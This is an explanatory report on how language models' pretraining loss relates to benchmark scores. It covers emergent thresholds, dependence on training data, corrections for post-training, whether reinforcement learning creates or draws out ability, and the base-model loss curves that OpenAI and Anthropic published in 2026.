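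This effect may account for the threshold on GSM8K, which sets mathematics word problems that take several steps and marks only the final answer. It does not account for the threshold on MMLU. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that a model gave to the correct option. This measure can rise gradually, but it also stayed at chance level until the loss reached the threshold. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options. It improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving every option 25%, because the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning the right ones.

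Lower base-model perplexity also improves reasoning without written steps, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects evidence that the correlation persists after further training.

### Why single benchmarks are hard to predict

A model's multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. The model gets the question right. After more training, it gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5%. Its loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.69 nats, but it now gets the question wrong.

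Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this reduces predictability. They tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the models' results correlated with their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, that share dropped to 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

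The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting those probabilities separately. Another solution is to measure the loss on the right answer instead of accuracy. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) does this for GSM8K, TriviaQA and the programming test HumanEval, on which its smaller models scored close to zero. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compares this loss, measured in bits per byte, with accuracy on models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss generally gave smoother trends than accuracy did, and where those trends were clear, the best training settings were almost the same as those chosen by the loss on ordinary text.

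A falling loss on the right answer does not show when a model will start getting questions right, so a forecaster who needs to know that still has to predict accuracy. Averaging over many benchmarks makes accuracy easier to predict, because the chance effects of particular wrong answers partly cancel out.

Scores on individual benchmarks can behave very differently from the average. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the results of an earlier study with 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got steadily worse.

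That figure is weaker evidence against a link between loss and task performance than it seems. Tasks on which scores suddenly jump are counted as unpredictable, even though models with lower loss do perform better on them. Some of the missing trends also came from testing too narrow a range of models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, but another found one across a wider range of losses. The results on CommonsenseQA are harder to explain. Scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, possibly because the two groups offered different numbers of answer choices. Predicting a task score from loss therefore requires checking how the two are related on the exact version of the task being used.

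### The training data determines the curve

Lourie and colleagues found a more serious problem when they compared models trained on different text. One group had trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and another on RedPajama, a broader mixture. The team measured their losses in two ways, on C4 and on code in 100 programming languages, and plotted their scores on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
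|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | The two groups score the same at equal loss | Models trained on C4 score much higher at equal loss |
| CoQA (questions about a conversation) | Models trained on RedPajama score higher at equal loss | Models trained on C4 score higher at equal loss |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns. The difference probably arises because RedPajama includes code while C4 has very little. Training on code lowers the loss on code much more than it improves common sense, so the RedPajama models appear to perform worse than their low loss would predict. Comparing loss across models trained on different data can therefore favour either group, depending on the test text.

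Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, set out to find which other choices matter. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and changed one ingredient at a time. Their measure of success was the loss on the correct answers to common benchmarks. It followed the loss on ordinary text according to

$$L_{\text{task}} = K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}.$$

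Here $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{task}}$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given collection could reach on the text and on the task, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Both limits depend on the training data. For example, a model trained only on novels may never predict chemistry well, however large it is.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or architecture usually made little difference, even when the team replaced a transformer with Mamba, which processes text very differently. Model size, context length and the settings of the training algorithm had almost no effect. The curve also held on tasks the models could not yet do. Mamba never beat chance on ARC Challenge, but its loss on the correct answers fell as predicted.

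These findings seem to conflict with the single line that Huang and colleagues drew through models with different training data, but the data probably differed less among those models. Developers of large general models use broadly similar mixtures of web pages, books, papers and code, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared sharply different collections, including one of pages selected for their educational value. The line's average error of three points could also include moderate effects of differences in data.

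Studies from 2026 mostly support the view that loss predicts scores when the data stays the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, models of different sizes, trained with several methods of expanding the data, all fell on one curve relating loss to scores. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested eight models on five benchmarks. The seven trained on altered versions of the text all beat the one that was not. However, ranking the models by loss gave a slightly different order than ranking them by accuracy, and single benchmarks were too noisy to settle the order.

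Lourie also became more optimistic, writing with Cho and colleagues in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that loss "fully captures capability" when the data does not change. The team trained two versions of the transformer, which differed in where they rescale the numbers passing between layers. On several tasks easy enough for small models, accuracy followed the same trend against loss in both versions. They recommend repeating this check whenever a model's design changes, since running a few tests costs far less than training. They also warn that changing the data breaks the relation. Developers keep changing their data, so this limits comparisons between companies, or between one company's models from different years. It also limits any list of abilities by loss level, such as the one OpenAI published in November 2026.

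### Equal loss and unequal transfer

Two models trained on the same data can have the same loss but differ in how useful they are for other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced such models in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained on artificial text from sources whose probabilities they knew, so they could calculate the entropy exactly and bring the loss very close to it. Their models learned to fill in missing tokens instead of predicting the next one, but the training used the same kind of loss. To test transfer, the team mostly trained a simple classifier on a model's internal representation of a sentence to predict, for example, the grammatical role of a hidden part of that sentence.

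They found three ways to change the result while the loss stayed almost the same. Models improved on the tasks if training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones, by 2 to 7 percentage points depending on the text. And the team could make a model worse by adding a training objective designed to spoil its usefulness for other tasks. For text generated by an artificial grammar with an entropy of 3.196 nats, the results were:

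| Model | Loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

For the last row, the team gave the classifier the exact probabilities of every missing token instead of using a trained network. This perfect predictor has no mimicry gap, but it was the least useful of the three because the classifier could not easily work out the grammar from a list of probabilities. Ordinary training seems to favour representations that are easier to reuse. Liu and colleagues link this to flatness, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the randomness in a standard training algorithm pushes a model towards flatter solutions once its loss has reached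 the minimum. In their experiments, the flatter of two models with equal loss generally did better on the tasks.

Du and colleagues reply that large language models are far from the minimum possible loss, so these results may not apply to them. This is a fair defence of their own curves, but it helps Barnett and Besiroglu less, because their argument concerns models very close to the minimum. However, Liu's team tested internal representations rather than the text that models produce, so their results do not refute that argument. Two models that reach the minimum exactly produce the same text with the same probabilities, so they must do equally well on any task that consists of continuing text. They can still differ in how much they gain from further training, and developers may also post-train them differently.

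At a loss above the minimum, models can differ in what they write as well. One may lose its nats on the choice of synonyms and another on arithmetic. Two recent papers describe mismatches between loss and performance in more realistic models:

- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small. In five groups of models built like Llama 2 and OLMo 2, lower loss tended to go with better performance after further training on tasks. But in three of the groups, some models with a lower loss did worse, and the setting that gave the lowest loss was not always the best one for the tasks.
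- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares designs for very deep networks. At one training speed, the standard design had a slightly lower training loss than a new one called Keel, but Keel did better on the tasks.

These are exceptions to a strong general trend, and the second suggests that architecture can matter more than Mayilvahanan and colleagues found. They are a problem mainly for someone choosing between models with nearly equal losses, since a large fall in loss will usually outweigh them.

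### When the relation can be trusted

Suppose a developer wants to use a new model's loss to predict how well it will analyse chemistry experiments, based on a curve relating loss to task performance in earlier models. The prediction is most reliable if those models trained on nearly the same data as the new one. If the developer has added a large collection of chemistry papers, the old curve may no longer apply, and the developer should retrain a few of the smaller models with the new data to see how the curve has shifted.

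The test text also has to match the task. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the loss on web pages, or general knowledge with the loss on code, the correlation was much weaker. Smaller mismatches also weakened it. The correlation between MMLU scores and loss was −0.89 on web pages and −0.93 on textbooks, which are closer to MMLU's exam questions. For mathematics problems that models solve by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone. For the chemistry task, the developer would probably need both papers and the code that chemists use to analyse data. The amount of text matters less. When Huang and colleagues tested general knowledge, the correlation stopped improving after about 3 million characters.

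A smooth measure, such as the average loss on correct analyses, will show progress before the model can complete a whole analysis. The developer should also record how often the model's analyses are right, since that is the rate they want to predict.

The greatest risk comes from extending the curve to losses that no model has reached. Suppose earlier models scored 20% at a loss of 0.60 bits per character and 30% at 0.50. A straight line and a curve with a constant growth factor both pass through these two points:

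| Loss (bits per character) | Score on a straight line | Score with a constant growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 25% | 24% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 68% |

The choice of curve hardly matters between the two known points, but it soon matters beyond them. If human chemists score 65%, the human-level loss is 0.15 on the straight line and 0.31 on the other curve. A model with a loss of 0.30 would then be well short of human level on the straight line but slightly past it on the other curve.

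The uncertainty is even larger if the developer has not yet trained the new model and must also predict its loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues repeatedly fitted a scaling law to separate samples of 128 training runs at each of four small sizes. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the lowest possible loss varied widely. When the team compared its two versions of the transformer, which one it predicted would have the lower loss at very large scale depended on whether it assumed that both would approach the same minimum.

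No curve fitted to test scores can predict the loss at which an ability will first appear. The 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained stayed close to chance on MMLU and the mathematics problems. Someone with only those results would have had no reason to expect scores to start rising at a loss of 2.2. Similarly, testing a model that cannot yet do original research doesn't reveal the loss at which it will.

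## Correcting for what post-training adds

The curves that relate loss to test scores mostly describe base models. Different post-training can turn the same base model into systems with very different abilities, so an estimate of a finished system's ability from its base model's loss needs a correction for post-training.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan compared the losses of several well-known models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI computes the ECI, a single score for general ability, by the method of Ho and colleagues. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic adds hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, and a reference note titled *Epoch AI* warns that scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's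 Loss Curve*, lists Kaplan's figures, which appear here beside the public scores from Epoch AI:

| Model | Release | Base-model loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
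| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 140 | 141.8 |

Each company measured loss on its own data, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's.

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points in AECI. The best reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, have improved by about 14 ECI points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a 22-point gain takes more than a year and a half.

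Loss alone can be a misleading guide to a model's score. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. o3's loss is only slightly lower than GPT-4o's, so a straight line through those two models would put o3 just 0.7 points above GPT-4o, at about 128. o3 actually scored 21 points higher than that, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

The two indexes agree to within 2 points on all seven models, so the pattern does not come from Anthropic's private benchmarks. The indexes are only partly independent, because Anthropic's includes much of Epoch AI's data.

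Not all of the 22 points come from training, because o3 can write pages of working before it answers a benchmark question, which a loss test does not allow. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports Pachocki's observation that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. A correction for post-training therefore also has to cover the extra computation a model uses while answering.

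DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers an even cleaner comparison because it built several models on exactly the same base model. DeepSeek-V3 has a public ECI of 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, which the company trained to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, came out less than a month later and scored 139.7. A revised R1 from May 2025 scored 142.0. Training the model to reason therefore added about 6.6 points, and four more months of post-training added 2.3, though the margins of error on the two R1 scores overlap.

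Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. The lower bound depends on competent post-training, since a base model may continue the text of a test question instead of answering it.

### Why a more able model can be a worse mimic

Suppose 60% of the people who write down an answer to some problem get it right, and the other 40% all make the same mistake. A base model that mimics them perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. Its loss on the answer is 0.67 nats, the lowest possible, and it is right 60% of the time.

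Reinforcement learning then rewards only the right answer. If the model's probability of giving it rises to 0.99, the loss on human answers becomes

$$-0.6\log 0.99 - 0.4\log 0.01 = 1.85 \text{ nats}.$$

The mimicry gap has grown from zero to almost 1.2 nats, and the model now gets the problem right 99% of the time. To reach low loss, a model must make the same mistakes as people, and as often, but it earns more reward by avoiding them. Changes in style also widen the gap. A post-trained model that always checks its work in the same orderly way will be easy to tell from a person, even if the checking makes it better at mathematics.

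Developers often limit how far the model can stray during this training by subtracting a penalty from the reward. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the new model to the starting model, the best trade-off is

$$q_{\text{new}}(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $q$ is the starting model and $r(x)$ the reward for output $x$. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. In the example, $\beta = 0.24$ multiplies them by about 65, from 1.5 to 97, which corresponds to the probability of 0.99.

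A correction therefore has to start from the base model's loss and estimate separately what later training has added.

### Ivanov's regression

The comparisons above involve only a few models. In November 2026 Ivanov, then at the research group Aether, estimated the average effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov included every reasoning model with a public ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on the machine.

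Newer models usually have better base models as well as better post-training, so comparing old scores with new ones would mix the two. Ivanov separated them by fitting

$$\text{ECI} = a - bL + ct,$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and $t$ is the release date of the post-trained model in years. The coefficient $c$ is the number of points that models gain each year at a fixed loss.

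The fit gave $c$ = 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), and loss and date together explained 90% of the variation in scores ($R^2$ = 0.90). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress would have continued without any fall in loss. Ivanov infers that a cap on loss alone could at most halve the pace of progress.

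Ivanov measured the losses on three mixes of text (web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection), each containing three datasets from after the models' training data ended. The choice of mix hardly changed the 52%. This answers part of a criticism by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that a loss measured on code is misleading because developers have been training on more code. Simple changes to the method also made little difference. Restricting the analysis to one company's models had a larger effect, but 52% still lay within the wider error bars.

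The estimate has several weaknesses:

- Nineteen models is a small sample, and models from the same company share data and methods, so they provide less information than 19 independent ones would.
- Release date stands in for everything that improved over time. That includes post-training, but also longer reasoning at the time of answering, leaked test questions and improvements in pretraining data that raise scores more than they lower the loss.
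- Open-weight developers can train on answers written by stronger closed models. The leading companies have no stronger models to copy, so their gains at a fixed loss may come at a different rate.
- All 19 are reasoning models. The regression measures how much reasoning models improve each year and leaves out the jump from an ordinary chatbot to a reasoning model.

The last of these explains why Kaplan's figures look so much larger, since the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 include that jump. From o1 to o3, which are both reasoning models, the public ECI rose by 4.4 points in four months, or about 13 points a year. This is nearly twice Ivanov's rate of 6.9, which suggests that Ivanov's rate may be too low for the leading companies, though this is only one pair of models. But the frontier as a whole has also moved faster than the open-weight frontier. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year, and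 Ivanov cites an Epoch figure of 16.6. If closed models also gained 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, that would be 42% to 49% of the frontier's yearly gain.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models, especially if a cap on loss left companies with no other way to improve their models.

### Adjusting an estimate of ability

An analyst who knows a base model's loss can use a regression like Ivanov's to estimate how well a finished system will do:

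1. Measure the base model's loss in the same way as for the models in the regression.
2. Fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ to those models. Ivanov's code is public, but $b$ has to be fitted again for a different test text or unit.
3. Put in the new model's loss and the release date of its post-trained version.
4. Add the uncertainty in the coefficients to the ordinary scatter of models around the line.

Suppose the fitted line gives a score of 140 for a given loss in January 2025. For a reasoning model with the same loss in July 2026, one and a half years later, the estimate is 140 + 1.5 × 6.9, or about 150. The interval for $c$ alone gives a range of 147 to 153.5. If the scores in the regression have a standard deviation of 6 points, an $R^2$ of 0.90 leaves a scatter of about 1.9 points around the line, which widens the range to roughly 145 to 155. This 10-point range equals about eight months of progress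 on Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, so the adjusted estimate is precise enough to place a model within a generation but not to rank close competitors.

Once benchmark scores are available for the finished model, they are better evidence of its ability than any estimate from loss. The regression is then useful for finding exceptions. A model far above the line may have unusually good post-training, or its training data may have included the test questions. If a model scores far below the line, better post-training of the same base model could probably raise its scores a lot.

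The date term also changes what a "human-level loss" means. Setting the score to a human level $s$ and solving for the loss gives

$$L^* = \frac{a + ct - s}{b},$$

which rises by $c/b$ each year. If $b$ were 200 points per bit per byte, the threshold would rise by about 0.035 a year. A threshold of 0.40 bits per byte in January 2025 would become 0.45 by July 2026, and a model that had fallen short at first could pass it without any change to its base model. Any list of abilities by loss level needs a date, and should say how the models were post-trained.

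### Drawing out ability or creating it

The regression shows that models improve at a fixed loss, but it does not show where the improvement comes from. One view is that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. Pachocki writes that the other methods in modern AI are mostly "*harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. In a *Nature* interview reported by The Decoder, Pachocki described pretraining as the stage when a model builds a "world model", a kind of internal map of reality.

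Researchers test this view by giving a base model many attempts at the same problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If post-training raises its success rate on a single attempt to 80%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already find the solution given enough attempts.

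Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better. With many attempts, often dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. An invented set of 100 problems shows how that can happen:

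| | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: 10% chance on 90 problems, none on 10 | 9% | 90% |
| Trained model: 90% chance on 70 problems, none on 30 | 63% | 70% |

Training has made the model reliable on 70 problems, but it no longer uses the approaches that occasionally solved 20 others. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model had low perplexity on the trained model's solutions, so it was already likely to write solutions of that kind. In contrast, training a model on solutions from a stronger model did let it solve problems that its base model could not.

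One reply is that a model given many attempts can be right by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing hardly ever works. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Under this check, the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead on AIME problems even with many attempts.

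Another reply is that the training in these tests was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it already did well, training brought little or no gain when the models were allowed many attempts.

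*ProRL* does not show that reinforcement learning can create an ability from nothing. Its starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so it was not a base model. Failing every attempt also does not prove that the model could not succeed, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

The penalty measures distance from a reference model, which the team also periodically replaced with a recent version of the model being trained. By the formula for the best trade-off, training with a fixed reference model and $\beta = 0.24$ can multiply the odds of success by only about 65, which would raise odds of one in a million to about one in 15,000. After each replacement, training can multiply the new odds by about 65 again, so the probability of success would be about 21% after three rounds and 95% after four. This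 calculation is idealized, because real training uses only attempts that the model makes, and a one-in-a-million success would almost never be among them.

Training on easier problems can get around that. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right a quarter of the time, so it finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on short problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model finds the full solution 35% of the time. One could say that training drew out a solution the base model could already write, or that it created an ability no user of the base model would have seen. Which description fits better depends partly on how many attempts should count. In scientific research, where checking one attempt can take months, a success rate of one in a million is too low to count as an ability.

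### What the results from 2026 add

The largest models show how much post-training can add at a given loss, though nobody outside the companies can run the same repeated-attempt tests on their base models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, the public ECI rose from 126 to 153. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher 14 months later. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

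If each base model has a limit to what post-training can draw out, OpenAI had not clearly reached it at this loss. From o3 to GPT-5.2, the ECI rose another 6 points in eight months. That is about 9 points a year, compared with 13 a year between o1 and o3, but the margins of error are too wide to say that progress was slowing.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is unclear to what extent further progress in post-training depends on better base models. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently.

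### What each answer means for the loss

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing ability, the loss measures a model's potential. Scores at a fixed loss should rise quickly while developers learn to use that potential, then level off, so Ivanov's $c$ should shrink unless base models keep improving. When a released model has a low loss but a weak score, better post-training could bring out much more ability, so testing only that version would underestimate what the base model makes possible. GPT-4.5 would be an example, since o3 scored higher despite having a worse base model.

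If reinforcement learning creates new ability, the loss indicates only how capable a model is before post-training. A company could keep raising scores at the same loss by spending more on reinforcement learning, and a regression based on past spending would underestimate those scores. Evaluators would have to test every finished model, because two systems with the same base could keep diverging in ability.

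The evidence best fits the view that short training on narrow tasks mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while long and varied training can lead it to solutions it would practically never have found otherwise. Even with long training, a better base model probably gains more, because it solves hard problems more often and so gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward. Ivanov's equation leaves this out, because it adds the same number of points each year whatever the loss. A term that multiplies loss by date would capture the effect, but 19 models are too few to estimate it well.

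On either view, post-training may bring human-level ability well before the mimicry gap is small enough to imply it.

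## Reading published loss curves and setting limits by them

OpenAI published the losses of its base models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. A company rarely shares such figures, because competitors can tell from them how good its pretraining is. Pachocki wrote that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

### Abilities listed by loss

OpenAI scored every model on the same small set of its own code. The company keeps such code out of training, according to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for training models.

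The table gives some of the losses reported by overfeed.news and in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss $L$ to $e^{-L}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens.

| Model | Date | Loss (nats per token) | Average probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
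| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on this scale started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70.

The link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematical ability was drawn after the fact. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The link also may not reflect a real threshold. The loss of OpenAI's models fell over the same years in which their post-training improved and they began to reason at length, so any ability that arrived late will coincide with a low loss. OpenAI could separate the effect of lower loss from the effects of these other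 changes by putting the GPT-4.5 base model through its current post-training. If the resulting system could do the same mathematics, a loss of 0.76 was not necessary for it.

The expectation for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is a real prediction, since OpenAI had disclosed no model with a loss that low. But "further transformative capabilities" could cover almost any impressive result. A testable prediction would specify the tasks, the computation the model may use on each, and the probability of success at a loss of 0.70.

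The test may come soon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated how fast the loss fell for most of 2026. At that rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the rate of earlier years, the same falls would take about 17 and 28 months.

### The bend in February 2026

METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, 13 of which the company had published. With $t$ in years and $t_0$ in February 2026, their fit is

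$$L(t)=\begin{cases}L_0-0.022\,(t-t_0) & \text{before } t_0\\ L_0-0.156\,(t-t_0) & \text{after } t_0.\end{cases}$$

The second slope is 7.1 times as steep as the first, and 机器之心 gives a plausible range of about 4 to 10 times. METR left the internal model out of the fit. Working back from GPT-6.2 Astra gives an $L_0$ of about 0.88.

A straight line poorly describes how the loss changed in the years before 2026. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only about 0.006 in the 14 months to GPT-4o. The slope of 0.022 is an average over the early drop and the long, nearly flat period that followed.

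The rise in ECI scores sped up much less than the fall in loss, as one would expect if post-training had supplied most of the earlier gains. Scores were already rising quickly while the loss was flat, so a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss could not make scores grow seven times as fast.

### What could have caused it

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually easy sample would lower all the losses together without bending the curve. But a small sample could contain a lot of one kind of program, and a model that had learned more about that kind would then improve faster on the test than on code in general.

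METR's horizontal axis could also distort the slope, because it shows models' release dates, not when OpenAI trained them. Suppose a company trains two models a year apart and releases the first after eight months and the second after two. The chart would place them six months apart, so the loss would seem to fall twice as fast as it did.

Ord's other objection is that recent models train on more code. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ivanov found that open-weight models with lower loss on code tend to have lower loss on web text too. But that sample included none of OpenAI's leading closed models, and a second curve measured on prose or scientific papers would be much better evidence. Raschka considers adjusting the amount of code in the training data one of the ordinary ways to improve pretraining.

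A change of tokenizer is a weaker explanation for the bend in 2026. OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000 with GPT-4o, but that was in 2024, so it cannot have caused the bend. It could have affected the earlier part of the chart, because longer tokens raise the loss per token, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 3% longer on this code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.878 on the old scale, and the flat stretch after GPT-4 would hide a real improvement.

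gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more ordinary history. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had better methods and a stock of computing power that it had not yet used for a large training run. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough for a large run, which outsiders usually estimate at three to four months. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

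OpenAI's numbers give this account some support. GPT-5.5 matched the loss of GPT-4.5 from 14 months earlier, so the first part of the steep fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.115 in 21 months, or 0.066 a year, which is three times the old rate instead of seven times.

The remaining explanation is that pretraining algorithms really did improve faster in 2026. How much faster depends on the entropy floor of OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. The table applies the exponents of the replicated Chinchilla fit to a fall from 0.88 to 0.76, the change over the nine months after the bend:

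| Assumed floor (nats) | Mimicry gap in February | Mimicry gap in November | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 4 times |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 8 times |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 23 times |
| 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 60 times |

Those exponents come from older models and general text, so the last column is only a rough guide. If the floor is 0.30, nine months of algorithmic progress at the usual rate of sixfold a year would explain the whole fall, but not why OpenAI had improved so little before. If the floor is 0.60 or more, the company must have found much better methods, done much larger training runs, or both.

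### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's series gives a way to check whether the bend belongs to the whole industry. Kaplan published losses from Claude 1 onwards, together with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. 机器之心 lists these values:

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
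| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

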